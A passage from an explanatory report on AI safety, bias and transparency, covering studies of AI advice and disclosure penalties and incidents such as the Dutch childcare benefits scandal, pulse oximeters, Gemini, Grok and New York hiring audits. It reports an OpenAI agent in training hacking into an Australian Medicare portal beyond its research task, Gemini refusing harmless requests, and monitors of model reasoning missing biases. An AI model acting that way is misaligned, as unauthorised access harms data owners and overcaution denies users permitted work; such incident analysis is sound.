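However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates, with a 60% chance of being right about each, will usually be more accurate for one group than the other. The last column of the table shows the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy throughout.

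| Condition | Decisions | Racial gap | Gender gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 26.7 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19.2 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 13.7 points |

Chance alone would produce the same pattern. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and judged that the unequal numbers of cases would not matter, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could account for the whole improvement. It doesn't explain why the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%. The idea remains promising, but a convincing test would give everyone the same number of cases in each condition and use a real model.

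### When disclosure has a cost

Transparency can also mean telling people that AI was used. If readers think less of work that used AI, disclosure hurts honest authors, and it might hurt some groups more than others.

In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article. They varied the author's apparent race and gender, and whether a note said that AI tools had assisted. The note lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the drop did not differ significantly by race or gender. Each of the 18 versions of the page had only about 110 readers, so the study could have missed small differences between groups.

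Two language models also rated the article, and their results did depend on the author. Without the note, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points above Asian ones, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rated women 0.13 points above men. With the note, these gaps largely disappeared. Cheong and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' fairness training is fragile. But the article was identical in every case, so if fairness means equal ratings for equal work, the note made the ratings fairer, by lowering them more for the groups the models had favoured.

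Human readers' dislike of AI writing seems hard to shift. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, found a persistent penalty for creative writing disclosed as AI-generated. Their 16 experiments involved 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. AI raters may be becoming more selective about what they penalise. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers of scientific papers did not penalise authors for disclosing AI assistance. Some marked a paper down if an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did if AI had done all the work.

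If people writing in a second language use AI more often, a rule that requires disclosure will disadvantage them more overall, even if readers penalize every disclosure equally. People who break the rule without being caught avoid the penalty. A journal or employer could reduce both problems by recording the disclosure but hiding it from the people who judge the work.

### Which transparency helped whom

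| Observer | What the observer could see | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A model's written reasoning | Notice that a hint influenced the answer | Worked in roughly 70% to 83% of cases, depending on the measure |
| Monitor | A model's written reasoning | Notice bias in hiring and lending | Missed many biases |
| Outside tester | Decisions on paired applications | Detect bias | Worked without any explanation |
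| Engineer | A model's internals | Remove racial and gender bias | Cut gaps to under 2.5 points |
| User | All of a simple model's workings | Correct a large error | Made people worse at it, unless a note flagged the unusual case |
| User | Highlighted words | Make fairer decisions | Helped or harmed, depending on the words |
| Reader | A note that AI had assisted | Judge an article | Slightly lower ratings, with no clear difference between groups of authors |

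The most reliable way to find bias was to change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changed. This requires permission to submit many test cases, which is a different kind of transparency from explaining a decision. A rejected applicant who receives an explanation sees only one decision. In the loan example, each explanation looked sensible until someone compared the two.

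## What incidents and audits of deployed systems show

Researchers who run an experiment decide in advance which failure to look for. Failures of deployed systems come to light through complaints, journalists, inquiries or a developer's own logs, often years late. Because these failures involve real institutions, investigators can also ask who was responsible for noticing them and whether dividing up the work made that harder.

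### Dutch childcare benefits

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud. Many had only made a small mistake on a form. The authority demanded the whole benefit back anyway, often tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed officials, ministers, legislators and judges, and the government resigned the following month.

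From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. According to a 2021 investigation by Amnesty International, the staff who checked the applications were given no reason for a high score.

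The case involved problems of safety, bias and transparency, each from a different part of the system. The harm was severe mainly because of the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which the courts upheld until 2019. Loss of property is enough to make this a safety problem under NIST's definition. The model helped determine who was harmed, and secrecy made both the rule and the model hard to challenge. If the authority had corrected only the model, the repayment rule would still have ruined families, though with less bias in which families were affected.

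People still dispute how much of the harm the model caused, because fraud teams also investigated all the clients of particular childcare agencies, and those investigations didn't require a risk score.

Dividing responsibility among watchdogs probably did some damage. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 families, focusing on missing evidence and long delays. In 2020 the data protection authority reported on the use of nationality. A single body with both remits might have connected the two problems sooner. But it would have needed files from the tax authority, which gave some parents copies of their own files with most of the text blacked out.

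### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate blood oxygen, can read too high on darker skin. Most use a fixed formula rather than AI, but manufacturers calibrate them on volunteers, so they can fail in the same way as a model trained on too few people from one group.

In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests from the same patients. In their main group, when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range that seldom alarms doctors, the blood test showed an oxygen level below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. Later research on Covid-19 found that doctors were more likely to recognise late, or not at all, that a patient qualified for treatment if the patient was Black.

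This is both a safety problem and a bias problem, and the same measurement shows both. It is also evidence against the idea that making one regulator responsible for both is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for whether oximeters were safe and whether they worked on dark skin, and its 2013 guidance told manufacturers to include some darker-skinned volunteers in their studies. But a study could have as few as ten volunteers, two of them with dark skin, and the main accuracy limit applied to everyone's readings combined.

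Suppose an oximeter is typically wrong by two percentage points for eight volunteers and by five for the two with dark skin, and that each volunteer gives the same number of readings. The FDA's measure squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root:

√((8 × 2² + 2 × 5²) / 10) ≈ 2.9

The limit for this kind of device was 3, so it would pass.

Researchers reported in 1990 that pulse oximeters made larger errors in Black patients. Little changed for 30 years because nobody was required to act on the finding. In January 2025, the FDA proposed testing the devices on at least 150 people and checking their accuracy separately across skin tones.

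### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot answered requests for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers with images of Black and Asian people in uniform. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave two causes. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. So measures against bias and against offensive content had both gone too far. This is Google's own account, and no outside inquiry has tested it.

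The incident was mainly about bias, in more than one sense. Google was trying to avoid stereotypes, such as showing every doctor as a white man, but many critics saw the result as political slant. Transparency was also a problem, because users did not see the correction behind the pictures. The incident is hard to call a safety problem under NIST's definition, because it did not endanger anyone's life, health or property.

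Google has not said publicly who designed or tested the correction, so outsiders can't tell whether separate teams were to blame. A bias team that checked only whether the prompt "a doctor" produced varied pictures would have passed the system. Adding a few dozen historical requests to the test would have exposed the fault, and Google could have done that without merging any teams.

The pictures did little direct harm, but the American order on "woke AI" cites this kind of error.

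### Grok's instructions and Grok's images

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and started publishing those instructions.

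Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse. xAI removed a recently added line from Grok's published instructions that had directed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In a fuller explanation, xAI said an update to other code had exposed the bot to outdated instructions for 16 hours, which led it to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

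The May disclosure did some good because outsiders could see one suspicious change and when xAI reversed it. But it did not prevent the second incident, and no one could have learned from the instructions what the other code was doing. This is a reason to doubt rules that rely on developers to disclose a model's instructions, as the "woke AI" order partly does.

The July posts could be both a safety failure and a bias failure under the British institute's original remit, but they are neither under most frontier safety frameworks.

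Grok caused more serious harm at the turn of the year, when users had it edit photographs of real women and some children to show them undressed or in very little clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers, then said it would block such edits of real people.

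Regulators responded quickly under many laws. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 under online-safety law, and California's attorney general followed two days later. Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing inquiry into X. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, partly to find out whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features.

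The harm was severe and fell mostly on women and girls, so it belongs under both safety and bias. This overlap made little difference to the response, because none of these authorities had to choose a category. They asked whether the images were illegal, whether X had misused personal data and whether it had done its risk assessment. The division between safety and bias may have mattered more inside xAI before release, where tests for weapons instructions or for stereotypes would have missed the problem. But xAI has not published enough to show who was responsible for checking for it.

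### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a breach by an internal OpenAI agent from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when, early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

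OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, didn't notice the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

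The breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The missing safeguards explain why nothing stopped the agent, but not why an agent asked to do research resorted to hacking. The timing also shows a weakness in rules that take effect when a company releases a model, since this one did its damage while still in training.

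This was a safety incident in the sense used for frontier AI, because an agent did something its developer had not authorised and did not notice. It was also a transparency failure, because the people affected learned of it months later. Nothing suggests that bias was involved, so adding bias specialists to the safety and transparency work would not have helped.

The division between technical staff and the people responsible for AI policy did matter. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures were built for malicious attacks and were not designed to identify an incident like this one. Technical staff treated the email as an ordinary vulnerability, so the people responsible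 for AI policy didn't hear about it early. The review recommends better information sharing between agencies and asks the government to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

Existing disclosure laws might not have required a report. California's SB 53 probably would not have, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death, injury or catastrophic risk. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans a dedicated AI safety regulator, with penalties for companies that do not quickly report cybersecurity incidents.

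### How incident databases sort such cases

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Each entry groups the news stories about one event and names the alleged developer, deployer and victims. Researchers can then classify the entry under separate schemes. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records whether there was tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, and whether the harm depended on characteristics such as race or sex. An incident can therefore count as both severe and discriminatory.

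The MIT AI Risk Repository collects descriptions of risks from dozens of published frameworks, rather than records of events, and sorts the risks in two ways. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was caused on purpose, and whether it was caused before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven subject areas, including "discrimination and toxicity" and "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

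MIT's domains separate safety from bias, as is usual, but include "lack of transparency or interpretability" under AI system safety. Unequal performance across groups falls under discrimination, however dangerous the errors are. An AI oximeter that missed low oxygen in Black patients would probably be classified as discrimination.

Here is how the Dutch case comes out under the two schemes.

| Scheme | Question | Dutch childcare benefits |
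|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Who deployed the system? | The Dutch tax authority |
| AI Incident Database | Who was harmed? | Parents and their children |
| CSET's scheme for the database | Was there tangible harm? | Yes, financial loss |
| CSET's scheme for the database | Did harm depend on a characteristic? | Yes, nationality |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human or AI? | AI if the cause was the scoring, human if it was the choice of inputs or the repayment rule |
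| MIT causal taxonomy | Intentional? | Probably not, though officials chose to use nationality |
| MIT causal taxonomy | When? | After deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Which domain? | Discrimination and toxicity, with lack of transparency as a second candidate |

The MIT causal entries are uncertain for the same reason people still argue about the scandal. A researcher who has to choose a single domain will presumably file the case under discrimination, so a chart of incidents by domain will count it there and not under opacity. Neither scheme has a category that fits a harsh repayment law well.

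Counts of incidents also depend on publicity. Anyone could see what was wrong with Gemini's pictures of soldiers, and they spread within hours. Each wrongly accused Dutch parent seemed to have an individual dispute with the tax office, which made the wider problem harder to notice. The public knows about the Medicare breach because OpenAI searched its own records and eventually reported what it found. If the database holds more cases of one kind than another, the difference may reflect what journalists cover and companies disclose more than how often each kind of failure occurs.

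Even a complete database would not show whether separate teams cause failures. For example, there is no comparable case to the Dutch tax authority in which one team was responsible for everything but the model and repayment rule were the same. Each claim here that a different arrangement would have helped is a judgement about something that did not happen.

### New York City's hiring audits

Audits could avoid the problem of publicity, because an auditor can examine a system whether or not anyone has complained. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires audits of software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website,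 and tell candidates that it uses the software. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a sign of possible discrimination. But the ratio can look reassuring when a tool rejects few people. If it passes 96% of men and 92% of women, the ratio is 0.96, although it rejects women twice as often.

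Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum. The city was using transparency to reduce bias, relying on embarrassment, the risk of lawsuits and job seekers' choices to push employers towards fairer tools.

*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how much transparency the law had produced. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a motivated job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

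The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether their use qualifies. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no posted audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders therefore cannot count the employers that fail to comply, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

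Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold the results. The city requires them to publish the figures, but other authorities and the courts enforce discrimination law, so an employer that complies may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue. The fine for one continuing violation is at most about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which reduced the risk, but rejected applicants can still sue.

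In this case, separating transparency from bias enforcement gave employers a reason not to publish their results. Legal protection for employers that publish a bad result and fix the problem might have helped, but the researchers found no official guidance offering it.

The audits also cover little, testing for race and sex but not age. In 2023 the federal employment regulator settled its first case about biased hiring software, which had automatically rejected older applicants. A New York audit would not have caught this. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which removed a fifth of the ratios in the published reports, mostly for indigenous groups. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

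*Applied and Filtered* (2026) illustrates what such an audit can miss. It examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired. The resulting impact ratio, about 0.93, would concern few people. Following candidates through each stage revealed five disparities, including gender ratios of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time ones. Barcelona is not subject to New York's law, and one agency doesn't show how often this happens, but an overall ratio can hide disparities like these in any hiring process.

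### Who checks the checkers

New York's state comptroller examined how the city enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test complaints to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for a firm that sells these bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

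The choice of companies was a bigger flaw than the quality of the review. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so it left out employers that had published nothing.

The department said it had no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. But applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know about. The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* had reported that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that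 the department rarely used it.

The department has since become more assertive generally. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned businesses in November to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. If the tougher enforcement extends to hiring software, more employers will publish their audits. But an employer whose tool selects women half as often as men will still comply with Local Law 144 if it posts that figure.
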